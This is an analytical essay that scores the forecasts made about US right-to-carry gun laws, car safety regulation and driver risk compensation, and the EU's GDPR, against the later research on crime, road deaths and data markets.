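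In an invented example, a robber expects $500 from a robbery, a 2 percent chance of a jail term he would pay $15,000 to avoid, and a 0.1 percent chance of a gunshot wound he would pay $100,000 to avoid. His expected gain is 500 − 300 − 100 = $100. After the law, stolen guns raise his expected takings to $525, the chance of jail drops to 1.74 percent, and the chance of being shot rises to 0.15 percent. His expected gain is now 525 − 261 − 150 = $114, so robbery becomes slightly more attractive. If the chance of being shot had doubled to 0.2 percent, his expected gain would have fallen to $64. The theory predicts the direction of each change but not its size, so it cannot predict whether robbery becomes more or less attractive overall.

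One reason to expect right-to-carry laws to deter little crime is that victims seldom use guns. *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (Donohue, Aneja and Weber, 2017) cites a five-year study of violent crimes in the United States in which victims defended themselves or threatened the attacker with a gun 0.8 percent of the time. But deterrence depends on the danger a robber expects, which he might overestimate.

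### "More guns, less crime"

The economists John Lott and David Mustard tested the deterrence argument in a 1997 paper in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, using crime figures for US counties from 1977 to 1992. As VerBruggen reports, they found that murder fell by nearly 8 percent in places that adopted right-to-carry laws, and violent crime as a whole by about 5 percent. They also found that criminals switched to property crime, as the argument predicts. The title of Lott's 1998 book, *More Guns, Less Crime*, became the claim's slogan.

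Lott and Mustard then calculated that if the remaining states had adopted the laws in 1992, there would have been about 1,500 fewer murders, 4,000 fewer rapes, 11,000 fewer robberies and 60,000 fewer aggravated assaults a year. Their paper measured the laws' effects after the fact in the states that adopted them early, but it was a forecast for the other states. Donohue and colleagues think the research may well have encouraged legislatures to pass the laws, in which case it helped create the conditions for testing its own forecast.

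### Years, controls and crack

Other researchers used much the same method and got different answers, which depended heavily on the years and controls they chose. Studies of earlier periods were more likely to find that the laws reduced crime, and studies restricted to later periods often found increases. Everyone agreed that a study should control for the state of the economy, for example, but not on whether to measure it by unemployment, incomes, poverty or some combination. Michael Maltz and Joseph Targonski also raised serious doubts about the quality of the county crime data.

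The crack cocaine epidemic probably explains much of why the estimates depend on the years studied. The states that held out longest against right-to-carry laws, such as New York, California and Maryland, were relatively urban. Their homicide rates rose unusually steeply until the early 1990s and then fell unusually steeply. A study that ends in 1992 compares the adopters with these states near the worst of the epidemic, which makes the laws look protective. Extending the study by twenty years takes in the holdouts' recovery and makes the same laws look harmful. Violent crime fell 42.3 percent from 1977 to 2014 in the states that resisted the laws and only 4.3 percent in those that adopted them, but that gap should not be attributed entirely to the laws.

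The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, appointed a panel of 16 to review the evidence. The panel's 2005 report concluded that "it is impossible to draw strong conclusions from the existing literature". Estimates shifted when researchers slightly altered the statistical model or added newer years of data, and some were imprecise. One member, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, dissented because he thought the evidence suggested that right-to-carry laws reduced murder, though he found their effect on other crimes ambiguous. The other 15 replied that the scientific evidence did not support his view.

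### Longer data and a higher crime rate

Donohue and colleagues responded to the panel's request for more data and better methods, publishing the final version of their paper in 2019. They added 14 years of crime data, up to 2014, and eleven more states that had adopted the laws. Using their preferred controls, they estimated that violent crime rose by about 9 percent after adoption. When they used Lott and Mustard's controls, the extended data suggested that murder increased.

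John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber compared each of 33 states that adopted a right-to-carry law between 1981 and 2007 with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states chosen to match its crime rate before the law. Ten years after adoption, violent crime was 13 to 15 percent higher on average than in the controls. The median state was 12.3 percent higher, so a few extreme cases do not account for the result. Murder and property crime were also higher, but not by enough to rule out chance.

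The paper uses an estimate that the crime rate falls 0.15 percent for each one percent rise in the prison population. By that estimate, a state would have to roughly double its prison population to cancel the increase.

A synthetic control is built to match a state's past, but unrelated events can still affect the comparison states afterwards. Synthetic Texas is nearly 60 percent California, about a third Wisconsin and a tenth Nebraska. Texas adopted its law in the mid-1990s, just as crime began to fall sharply in the urban states that had not adopted such laws. If better policing or the end of the crack epidemic reduced crime in California more than it would have in Texas, the estimate of the Texas law's harm includes that difference.

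### Stolen guns and unsolved crimes

John Donohue then worked with Samuel Cai, Matthew Bondy and Philip Cook to study why crime might have risen. The 2022 version of their study covered 47 large cities from 1979 to 2019. After a right-to-carry law, violent crime with guns rose 29 percent and gun robbery rose 32 percent. The value of stolen guns, which they used as a stand-in for the number stolen, rose 35 percent, though this estimate was just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The share of violent crimes that police cleared, usually by making an arrest, fell 13 percent.

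The estimates changed as the study grew. *Why do right to carry laws increase violence?* (Donohue, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the version in the Journal of Urban Economics, used 217 cities and reported that gun theft rose 50 percent and clearance rates fell 9 to 18 percent. An intermediate version, *Why Does Right-to-Carry Cause Violent Crime to Increase?* (Donohue, Cai and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023), reported that violent crime rose about 20 percent in cities of more than 250,000 people, but only about 2 percent, indistinguishable from zero, in the smallest quarter of the cities. Robbery rose a lot, which is hard to reconcile with the deterrence argument because robberies mostly happen outside the home, where concealed guns should deter robbers most.

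Increased gun theft and weaker policing explain less of the rise in violent crime than the size of those changes suggests. In 2022 the National Criminal Justice Association summarised the paper's first version as attributing roughly two-thirds of the rise to them, but the 2023 revision attributes only about a quarter. On the logarithmic scale the researchers use, gun theft rose by 40 points, and they estimated that each point raises violent crime by 0.09 points, or 3.6 in total. Clearance rates fell by 9 points, and each point of decline adds an estimated 0.12 points, or 1.1 in total. Together these account for 4.7 points of the 18.5-point rise in violent crime.

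Donohue and his co-authors think this understates the true share, partly because thieves' customers carry stolen guns across state lines. With a larger estimate of policing's effect, taken from other research, the share could reach 64 percent. But neither 0.09 nor 0.12 is statistically distinguishable from zero, since both come from comparing only 39 cities. The published version calls the evidence on clearance "more tentative". Most of the measured rise therefore has some other cause, possibly angrier disputes, criminals arming themselves, or something unrelated to the law.

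### The objections

Carlisle Moody and Thomas Marvell, and separately William English, showed that the 2019 result disappears under changes to the model that VerBruggen considers defensible. One such change is to the weight given to each state. Weighting states by population lets a few large states dominate the result, while weighting them equally makes a death in Wyoming count dozens of times as much as a death in California. There are respectable arguments for either choice.

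English also measured the laws by the number of permits in force, instead of by whether a state has a law, and found no effect on violent crime. This measure is sensible because a law that produces few permits should do little good or harm. But states publish so little permit data that English had to estimate the number for more than half of the observations from states with the laws.

VerBruggen's most interesting objection is about murder. Guns make fights deadlier, so if the laws bring more guns into fights, the homicide rate should rise. Police also record homicides far more reliably than assaults, which depend on victims reporting them. Yet Donohue's work finds the clearest increases in violent crime overall, with smaller and uncertain increases in homicide. Part of the answer may be that murders are rare, which makes their rate noisier and a true effect harder to detect. The findings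 on gun robbery also support Donohue a little, because the rise is largest where guns are involved.

VerBruggen also applied several newer statistical methods to state data from 1981 to 2019. None showed a significant effect in either direction when he included controls. Some showed an increase in violent crime when he left them out, but there was little sign of a meaningful reduction. He wrote that twenty-five years of research had made "more guns, less crime" results rare but had not shown that the effect was large enough to measure with confidence.

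Researchers still disagree about the laws' effects on gun theft and policing. The National Rifle Association (2024) publicised a paper in which Moody and Lott found no significant link between the number of permit holders and gun theft or police effectiveness. By contrast, Stephen Billings compared permit holders in the county around Charlotte, North Carolina, with similar people who had no permit, and found the permit holders 268 percent more likely to have a gun stolen. Moody and Lott had also argued that states which adopted the laws early fared differently from those which adopted them late. Bondy, Cai and Donohue (2023), in *Estimating the Effect of U.S. Concealed Carry Laws on Homicide*, tested other cutoffs between early and late adopters and rejected this claim. They attributed Moody and Lott's result to a flaw in the older method, which can give misleading results when a law's effect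 differs between states or over time. The same flaw affects much of the older literature on both sides.

Donohue has served as an expert witness in firearms litigation, and Lott leads a research centre that argues for wider carrying of guns, so their choices of model deserve scrutiny.

### How RAND's rating changed

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, reviewed studies of gun laws for a decade and graded the evidence for each claimed effect. Its 2020 announcement of the review's second edition, *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information*, reported "limited" evidence that right-to-carry laws increase violent crime. RAND based that grade on two good studies that found an increase, against three that found no clear effect. It acknowledged that one could argue for a lower grade, because the evidence was inconclusive for each type of violent crime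 considered separately.

Less than three years later, RAND raised its rating of the evidence on these laws to "supportive", its highest grade. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) observes that states had adopted them, along with stand-your-ground laws, believing they would reduce violence, and that a growing body of evidence suggests they increase it. If so, right-to-carry laws backfired. The arithmetic of offsetting behaviour makes backfire look unlikely because it assumes that a rule has a sizeable direct benefit for people's responses to erode. The direct benefit of right-to-carry laws, deterrence, may have been tiny from the start.

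RAND (2026) released the fifth and final edition of its review in January, covering 207 studies. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND gives its highest grade to the evidence that right-to-carry laws increase total homicides, gun homicides and overall violent crime, and a "moderate" grade to the evidence on assaults. The addition of homicide weakens VerBruggen's objection but does not fully answer it. RAND's grades reflect how many sound studies agree, but many of these studies use the same FBI crime figures and share authors, so there are fewer independent confirmations than papers. *Examining the Impact of Permitless Firearm Legislation and COVID-19 on Crime* (November 2025) still describes the findings on carry laws as showing no robust pattern.

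### Carrying without a permit

By 2026, 29 states had gone further and dropped the permit requirement. Parker's *Jumping the Gun* (2026) compares monthly police data from eleven states that did so between 2015 and 2019 with data from states that did not. In the year after adoption, violent crime rose 7 percent, and aggravated assaults with guns rose 12 percent. Assaults with other weapons did not change significantly, which is more consistent with an effect of guns than with a general rise in crime. Property crime did not change either, so there is no sign of the shift from robbery to theft that Lott and Mustard reported.

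Gun assaults began to rise after legislators passed right-to-carry laws but months before the laws took effect. Parker, in *Guns in Public*, takes this as a sign that gun owners started carrying early, but violence may already have been rising for other reasons. The eleven states in the study are less urban than average, and the study follows them for only a year.

Evidence that people respond to changes in gun laws is much firmer than evidence about how those changes affect crime. INFORMS's *New Research Reveals Concealed Carry Shall Issue Laws Increase Handgun Purchases* (2025) reports that, among laws loosened between 2010 and 2017, right-to-carry laws significantly increased handgun purchases, and more than 70 percent of the extra purchases were by people who had bought guns before. Dropping the permit requirement had no noticeable effect on purchases. Parker's results are compatible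 with this if existing owners carried their guns more often.

Kagawa, Reeping and Laqueur (2025), in *Effects of implementing permissive campus carry laws on rates of major violence*, studied Arkansas, Georgia and Texas, which allowed people to carry guns at 106 public colleges and universities. They found no clear rise or fall in violent crime or burglary on campus, which gives little support to either side of the debate.

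### Predictions after *Bruen*

In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* that states could not require applicants to show a special need to carry a gun. States that still had this requirement had to issue permits to anyone who otherwise qualified. The ruling prompted dated predictions from several sides.

New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, said the Supreme Court's 2022 right-to-carry ruling would "make America a less safe country". *Projected Health Outcomes Associated With 3 US Supreme Court Decisions in 2022* (Gaffney, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2023) projected that the ruling would lead to 152 more deaths a year in six states and Washington, DC, with a range from 0 to 304. It took from earlier studies a rise in gun homicides of 3 to 9 percent and assumed that new state restrictions would cancel all, half or none of it, which gave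 a range of 0 to 9 percent. It then applied the midpoint, 4.5 percent, to the 3,375 gun homicides recorded in those places in 2020. Seven of the 152 projected deaths were in Washington, DC, where, by VerBruggen's account, a court had already imposed right-to-carry in 2017.

Lott and Mustard's figures imply that right-to-carry laws reduce murders by about 8 percent. In October 2022, VerBruggen predicted that the effects would be subtle and argued that the expectations of both supporters and opponents were largely misplaced.

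Since then, permits have multiplied and crime has fallen. Lott (2026) reports in *Gun Safety* that New Jersey went from 1,212 permit holders in 2022 to 57,245 in 2025, while its murder rate fell from 3.9 per 100,000 people to 2.4 in 2024, and perhaps to 2.0 in 2025. Violent crime fell in all six states that had to change their permit rules. The Outdoor Wire (2026) notes that several of the sharpest falls in homicide came in cities where officials had to start issuing permits.

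Anyone who expected visible bloodshed was wrong. But these are before-and-after comparisons, like Ribicoff's forty lives, and Lott himself says that the national murder rate was heading for a record low in 2025. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, said the earlier part of the decline was probably due to the return to normal life after the pandemic and to investment in violence prevention. If the ruling had raised New Jersey's murder rate by 4.5 percent, the 2024 rate of 2.4 would have been about 2.3 without it. A difference that small would be impossible to see in a fall from 3.9, and an 8 percent reduction would be almost as hard to see.

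A proper comparison is hard because no state has kept the old rule, so researchers must compare the newly changed states with states where the laws may still be having effects. Thirteen states, with 34 percent of the US population, have also dropped their permit requirements since 2021. Little time has passed since the change, and the 13 to 15 percent estimate was for ten years after adoption. A spokesman for New Jersey's attorney general pointed out, in SAN's *NYC training demand rises for carry permits; NJ sets application records*, that criminals often use guns acquired years earlier.

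Both arguments also depend on many people carrying guns, and so far few do. About one in 160 New Jersey residents has a permit. New York City, with more than eight million residents, had approved just over 17,000 permits by October 2025. Robbers there have little more reason than before to fear that a victim is armed, and car thieves are little more likely to find a gun.

VerBruggen suggested that reluctant states could limit any harm by requiring long training and high fees. *Beyond Bruen* (Donohue, Benavides and colleagues, 2024) examined state laws from 2000 to 2022 and found that such requirements did not deter applicants or change rates of violent crime, gun theft or accidental shootings. Few states changed their requirements in those years, so the evidence is weak, but it does not support the hope that these requirements alone will cancel the effect of right-to-carry laws.

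### Scoring both arguments

| Claim | Armed citizens deter criminals | More guns in public bring more crime |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Unresolved. More people carry, but Parker found no shift to property crime. | Hit. Handgun purchases rose, and gun theft probably did. |
| Direction | Probable miss. | Probable hit for violent crime, less certain for murder. |
| Size | Miss. The 8 percent fall in murder did not survive longer data. | Unresolved. The projection of 152 deaths is too small to detect so far. |
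| Completeness | Miss. It left out theft and the effect on police. | Unresolved. Theft and policing explain only part of the measured rise. |

The verdicts on the direction of the effect are only probable because the crack epidemic and its aftermath may still distort the long-term comparisons, and because reasonable changes to the model can make the estimated increase disappear. Later research seems much less likely to return to Lott and Mustard's finding than to find no effect. VerBruggen's forecast that *Bruen* would have subtle effects fits events so far, but it is hard to prove wrong because such effects would be too small to detect.

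## Car safety rules and riskier driving

Since the 1970s, economists and safety researchers have argued about how much drivers offset the benefit of car safety devices by taking more risks, a response known as risk compensation or the Peltzman effect. Both sides accept that the direct benefit is large, unlike the deterrent effect that supporters of right-to-carry laws relied on, which may have been tiny. Laboratory evidence suggests that seat belts prevent 40 to 50 percent of the deaths front-seat passengers would otherwise suffer in crashes.

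In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. According to a Cato Institute article, supporters of the belt standards predicted that the death rate of car occupants would fall 10 to 25 percent by 1972. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20 percent higher without the devices.

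### Why protection might make drivers take risks

Sam Peltzman argued that people drive fast or follow closely to save time, which they can spend earning money, and that the risk of a crash holds them back. When a car protects its driver better, the driver has less to fear from a crash and takes a little more risk. Under this argument, crashes become more frequent but less deadly for the people inside the cars. More pedestrians and cyclists die, because they face the extra crashes without any extra protection. Peltzman also argued that some buyers would have paid for safer cars anyway, so only the protection beyond that should be credited to the rules.

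The theory does not determine how much extra risk drivers will take. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, show that a driver who gains an airbag could keep all of the added safety, give up some or all of it by driving faster, or even end up less safe than before. The psychologist Gerald Wilde had gone further in 1982, arguing that people have a fixed target level of risk and adjust their driving to meet it, which would make every safety device futile.

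An invented example shows what the size of the response depends on. Suppose a driver chooses the speed s that minimises

cost = T/s + (I + F) × s⁴

Here T/s is the cost of time on the road, I reflects the driver's fear of being killed, and F covers every other cost of speed, such as fines and fuel. The chance of a crash rises with the fourth power of speed. A new device then cuts the driver's risk of dying in a crash, and therefore I, by 40 percent. The last column uses a ratio of seven car occupants killed for every person killed outside a car, roughly the American ratio in the 1980s and 1990s.

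| Fear of death as a share of the cost of speed | Speed | Crashes, and deaths outside cars | Deaths inside cars | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | +11% | +50% | −10% | −2% |
| Half | +5% | +20% | −28% | −22% |
| A tenth | +1% | +3% | −38% | −33% |

Nearly complete offset is therefore possible, but only if drivers think of little except their own death when they choose a speed.

### The 1975 estimate and its critics

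Peltzman estimated statistically how many people would have died without the rules, based on how deaths had varied with economic and other variables. He compared this estimate with the actual toll and found no difference to attribute to the rules, concluding that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". The data suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a monograph from the same year, Peltzman (1975) was more cautious about the mechanism and called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

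The finding concerned the effect of rules already in force, but it also served as a forecast for later belt-wearing laws and airbag requirements.

The estimated effect of the rules depended on how many deaths were expected without them, and the federal standards covered the whole country, so there were no untreated states to compare. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, put the average fall in the US road death rate at 3 percent a year between 1920 and 2010. Six years at that pace gives a fall of 17 percent, the same as engineering studies credited to the safety devices. If the underlying trend was 2 percent a year, the fall would have been 11 percent. An error of one percentage point in the trend could therefore hide or create a third of the supposed benefit.

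An early *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, published with his reply, reconstructed his time-series equations and showed that they were unstable and therefore useless for prediction. It also objected that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily and that his comparisons across places disagreed with his comparisons over time.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, argued that Peltzman had used unsuitable proxies and combined deaths that should have been separated. The clearest problem was motorcyclist deaths, which rise when more people take up motorcycling. A model that treats these deaths as a sign of reckless car driving will wrongly attribute the increase to the safety rules. When Robertson accounted separately for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and dropped the distorting proxies, the same model indicated that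 regulation had reduced deaths. He found no effect on pedestrians.

Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting behaviour. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also built on Peltzman's work. They found some offsetting in national figures over time, but the engineering benefit appeared to be much larger. They thought the important question for policy was how much offsetting occurs.

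Low belt use may partly explain Peltzman's result, since unworn belts don't protect people, however carefully they drive. The early rules put belts in cars but did not make anyone wear them, and Maheshri and Winston report that only 19 percent of Americans wore them as late as 1985.

### Laws that made people wear belts

New York began requiring people to wear seat belts in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed at different times, which let researchers compare states. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003) uses data for all fifty states and Washington, DC, from 1983 to 1997, including roadside counts of seat belt use.

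Cohen and Einav found that each one percent increase in seat belt use cut occupant deaths by about 0.13 percent. In the raw data, states with higher belt use had more occupant deaths, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. The relationship reversed when Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time. They then isolated the changes in belt use that came from the laws, reasoning that politics rather than the death toll determined when a state acted. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt ("primary" enforcement) raised use by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 11 for laws that let police fine only drivers stopped for something else ("secondary" enforcement).

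The study tested for risk compensation by checking whether belt use affected deaths among people outside cars, because belts don't protect them and more careless driving would kill more of them. It found no statistically significant effect. There were only about 5,000 such deaths a year, compared with 35,000 occupant deaths, so a small increase would be hard to detect.

Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, or 4 to 8 percent of road deaths. The federal government claimed 5,536, or 14 percent, which matches a simple calculation in which belts cut a wearer's risk by 45 percent and nobody changes how they drive. Cohen and Einav's estimate is about a quarter to a half of the government's. Riskier driving could account for some of the shortfall, since extra crashes also kill people inside cars. But cautious people are the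 most likely to obey a belt law and were already less likely to crash, so there would be a shortfall even if nobody drove differently.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019, by which time 21 more states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary laws cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent. The effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the model. Most versions of the model again showed no increase in deaths outside cars. With states weighted by population, however, upgrading to primary enforcement was associated with more of these deaths in three of four versions, as Peltzman would predict. Some doubt therefore remains, as it does for right-to-carry laws, where weighting also changed the results.

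Maheshri and Winston contrast reductions in deaths of around 10 percent in studies of whole populations with 40 to 60 percent in crash tests and studies of people who had crashed. They attribute the gap to the crash-based methods, which ignore how drivers respond to belts and what kind of people wear them. That criticism is fair, but those methods also estimate the benefit to a person wearing a belt, not the fall in deaths across a population. If belts cut a wearer's risk of death by 45 percent, as laboratory estimates suggest, a law that raised use from 31 percent, the average before the laws, to 53 percent would cut deaths by about 11 percent. That is not far above the 5 to 9 percent that Anderson and colleagues found.

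### Airbags, antilock brakes and racing cars

Winston and colleagues followed individual drivers because careful drivers may be more likely to buy safe cars. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to official accident records for 1992 to 1996, before the government required airbags. In that period, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking so the driver can still steer. To separate the devices' effects from the buyers' caution, the researchers used insurance discounts and earlier ownership of the same devices, which affect what people buy but should not affect how often they crash.

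Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers concluded that drivers had used the extra protection to make faster trips, and they counted the faster trips as a benefit to those drivers even if the devices did not save lives.

The data are too thin to support that conclusion. Of the accidents in the sample, 614 involved only property damage and just 16 involved an evident injury or worse. The paper estimates that airbags cut the chance of such an injury by about 20 percent, with a standard error of 25 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 69 percent fall to a 29 percent rise. The paper gives two figures for the fall in injuries that regulators had predicted, 20 percent and up to 40 percent. If the prediction was 20 percent, the estimate implies no offset, and if it was 40 percent, the estimate implies that riskier driving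 offset half the benefit. Winston and colleagues concede in a footnote that they cannot reject either partial or complete offset.

More direct observations suggest that drivers do respond to antilock brakes. The paper cites evidence that taxi drivers who had them followed the vehicle in front more closely, and that car models with antilock brakes had somewhat higher average insurance claims. Drivers can feel better brakes whenever they stop, but they don't notice an airbag until they crash.

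The response is clear in motor racing. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) describes a study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, after it made a head-and-neck restraint compulsory. Serious driver injuries almost disappeared, but accidents per race increased. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports that Formula One's safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which would mean that riskier driving completely offset the safety gains. Racing drivers are paid to be fast and have no speed limits to obey, so they are closer to the top row of the table above than any commuter is.

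### Cars that brake for the driver

Driver-assistance systems warn of hazards, brake automatically or help keep a safe distance, but a driver who trusts them might look at a phone instead of the road. In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) tested the effect of these systems on ordinary roads by matching every vehicle registered in Texas between 2010 and 2018 with police accident reports. Manufacturers often added the systems to expensive versions of a model first, so the researchers could compare near-identical cars with and without them. The Acura MDX, for example, got them in its top version in 2015 and its middle version in 2018, while the cheapest version went without.

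Where the systems were available, cars had 14 percent fewer single-vehicle accidents and 11 percent fewer accidents involving other vehicles. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third. The effect on fatal accidents involving several vehicles was near zero, with a range from 22 percent fewer to 28 percent more.

These figures already include the effect of any carelessness that the systems encourage. They do not measure the size of that effect separately, but it did not cancel the benefit. Buyers of the newly equipped versions differed little from earlier buyers in age and income, though they were more inclined to adopt new technology. Winston and Maheshri had also worked on the 2006 paper, so they seem unlikely to be biased against finding an offset.

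### Scoring the predictions

Peltzman has since called his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work". In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He stands by the theory and says his critics dispute only the size of the response in particular cases. That is true of Crandall and Graham, but Robertson concluded that the evidence did not support the theory at all.

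Peltzman's prediction that drivers would respond to safety measures by taking more risks was right in racing and probably right for antilock brakes, but the evidence for seat belts is unresolved. His prediction that total deaths would not fall was wrong for belt laws and probably for the 1960s rules too. He also overestimated the size of the effect for belts, since riskier driving may have offset some of their benefit but did not offset all of it. The size of the effect for airbags is unresolved. Whether his explanation was complete is also unresolved, because low belt use could have made the early rules look useless without any change in how people drove.

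Regulators correctly predicted that seat belt laws would raise belt use and reduce deaths, but their forecast of the size of the effect was off by a factor of roughly two to four on Cohen and Einav's estimates. The forecast was also incomplete, because regulators treated the people a law persuades to buckle up as if they were average drivers. Whether the earlier promise of a 10 to 25 percent fall by 1972 was met is unresolved, because testing it requires an estimate of how many deaths would have occurred without the rules, and the uncertainty of that estimate also undermined Peltzman's study.

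## European privacy law and the market for data

The European Union passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began enforcing it in every member state on 25 May 2018. Researchers therefore could not compare member states with and without the law, the same problem they had faced on a smaller scale with the federal car standards of the 1960s.

The GDPR covers any information relating to a person, including online identifiers such as cookies, small files that websites store in a browser to recognise it later. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use such data. One is consent, which must be an active choice, so a pre-ticked box does not count. People can ask to see, correct, delete or move their data, and they can object to its use. Organisations must use no more data than they need, protect it, and report breaches within 72 hours. The maximum fine is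 €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger. Foreign firms that target people in the EU must also comply.

### What critics and supporters expected

The critics argue that the fixed costs of compliance favor large firms. Spending $100,000 on compliance takes 5 percent of revenue from a firm that sells $2 million a year, but 0.01 percent from one that sells $1 billion. The critics therefore expect small firms to shrink, close or never start, investors to put less money into new ones, and large firms to gain market share. Consent requirements could add to this advantage. In 2015 the economists James Campbell, Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker argued that people would agree more readily to share data with large, established firms than with small, unfamiliar ones.

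*A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation*, a law review survey of 31 studies, also collects press forecasts. According to a poll reported in March 2018, 68 percent of American companies expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on compliance, and another 9 percent expected to spend more. Two other pieces appeared too late to count as forecasts. A Forbes article argued a month after enforcement began that the law would make big technology companies bigger, and the think tank ITIF (2018) wrote in November 2018 that people had "widely predicted" harm to European technology firms. Some in the advertising industry had expected much worse. Duncan Arthur, an advertising executive, recalls in *Post-GDPR, How Many Will Really Opt Out Of Personal Targeting?* claims that automated ad buying would crumble.

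Supporters also reasoned from incentives. They argued that people could refuse to share their data if websites had to ask, and that people who felt protected would trust online services more. They expected fines based on worldwide revenue to worry the largest platforms most, since those platforms earn their money from data. In March 2018 Wired published the view that the law was "a chance to flip the economics of the industry". The European Commission had promised in 2012 that a single law would save money for firms operating in several member states.

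Neither side estimated the size of the effect it expected on privacy, competition or investment. Both could also be right, because the critics mostly made Hirschman's jeopardy argument, and a law can protect privacy while making markets less competitive.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

Garrett Johnson, an economist who worked on several of the main studies, reviewed the research in *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023). He explains that it is hard to find a comparison group the law did not affect. A Canadian shop that ships to Europe has to comply, and many international firms applied the same standards to all their customers, so a comparison with such firms understates the law's effect. And because the law took effect across nearly all of Europe on one day in May 2018, any other shock to the European economy after that would look like a result of it.

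Compliance was also patchy. In surveys, most firms said they were not ready at the deadline. Of 30 national data protection authorities, 21 said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed, and none fined websites or their advertising partners for breaking the cookie rules until December 2020. A study of 2018 therefore measures the law's effects when many firms were not yet complying and few regulators were enforcing it.

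Enforcement, however, varied between countries. In 2008 the European Commission asked organisations in each country how strict their data regulator was. Germany's and Sweden's regulators ranked as the strictest, and Bulgaria's and Greece's as the laxest. Several studies find larger effects after 2018 in the countries with stricter regulators, even after allowing for differences in income. The survey was ten years old by then, but there is no obvious reason why a Europe-wide slowdown unrelated to privacy would be larger in those countries.

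The last problem Johnson describes is specific to privacy law. People who refuse to let firms record them are also missing from the records that economists use.

### Lost customers or lost records

In *Regulating Privacy Online*, Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024) studied 1,084 firms that used Adobe Analytics, a service that counts visits and sales on a website. They compared the change in each site's figures after the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018 with the change at the same time in 2017. This removes the usual seasonal pattern and avoids the need for unaffected websites as a comparison group, but it assumes that 2018 would otherwise have followed the same path as 2017. Adobe recorded 12 percent fewer page views and 12 percent less revenue from EU users after the GDPR took effect.

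Some of those customers had gone, but others were still buying and had only refused to let Adobe record them. *Balancing act*, Goldberg's summary for the Stanford research institute SIEPR, explains how the team told them apart. The visitors who remained in the data viewed more pages and spent more per visit than visitors had before, which suggests that the missing ones were mostly light users. The team estimated that between 0.6 and 11.7 percent of users had refused. At 11.7 percent, refusals explain almost the whole fall and real revenue dropped by only about 0.4 percent, while at 0.6 percent almost all of the loss was real.

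The same study could therefore support a claim that the law cost websites a tenth of their European business or almost none of it. The real losses came mainly through display advertising and email, as you would expect from a law that makes marketing harder to target.

The results of other web traffic studies also differ. One found a fall of 5 percent at first and 10 percent later, another found a fall of 15 percent in 2019, and a study of news and media sites found little change. Johnson points out that it is unclear how the companies supplying these figures count people who refuse consent. Small sites seem to have lost more than large ones. In the first of these studies, less popular websites lost 10 to 21 percent of their visits, and more popular ones lost 2 to 9 percent.

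### Concentration among web vendors

Most websites use outside vendors to place advertisements, measure audiences, host videos or add social media buttons. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. A site contacts its vendors whether or not they keep a record of the visitor, so visitors' refusals to be tracked distort these data less than they distort vendors' own records.

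One week after the deadline, websites had cut their links to vendors by 15 percent, and concentration in the vendor market had risen by 17 percent. The measure of concentration was the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. If four vendors have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of all links, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If every website then drops the smallest vendor, the others have about 44, 33 and 22 percent, and the index rises by 19 percent to about 3,580, although none of them has gained a customer.

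Google's share of the market rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent and Facebook's from 3.4 to 3.6 percent. But the market shrank by 15 percent, so Google's new share equals 27.1 percent of the old market, and Google probably lost about 6 percent of its links. The critics seem to have been roughly right that the largest firms would gain ground on their rivals, and the supporters seem to have been roughly right, for a time, that websites would share less data with those firms too.

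Concentration rose just as much where websites did not ask for consent, so the preference for large vendors came from the websites rather than their visitors. This was not the mechanism Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker had described. The websites may have thought that large vendors offered better products or posed a smaller legal risk.

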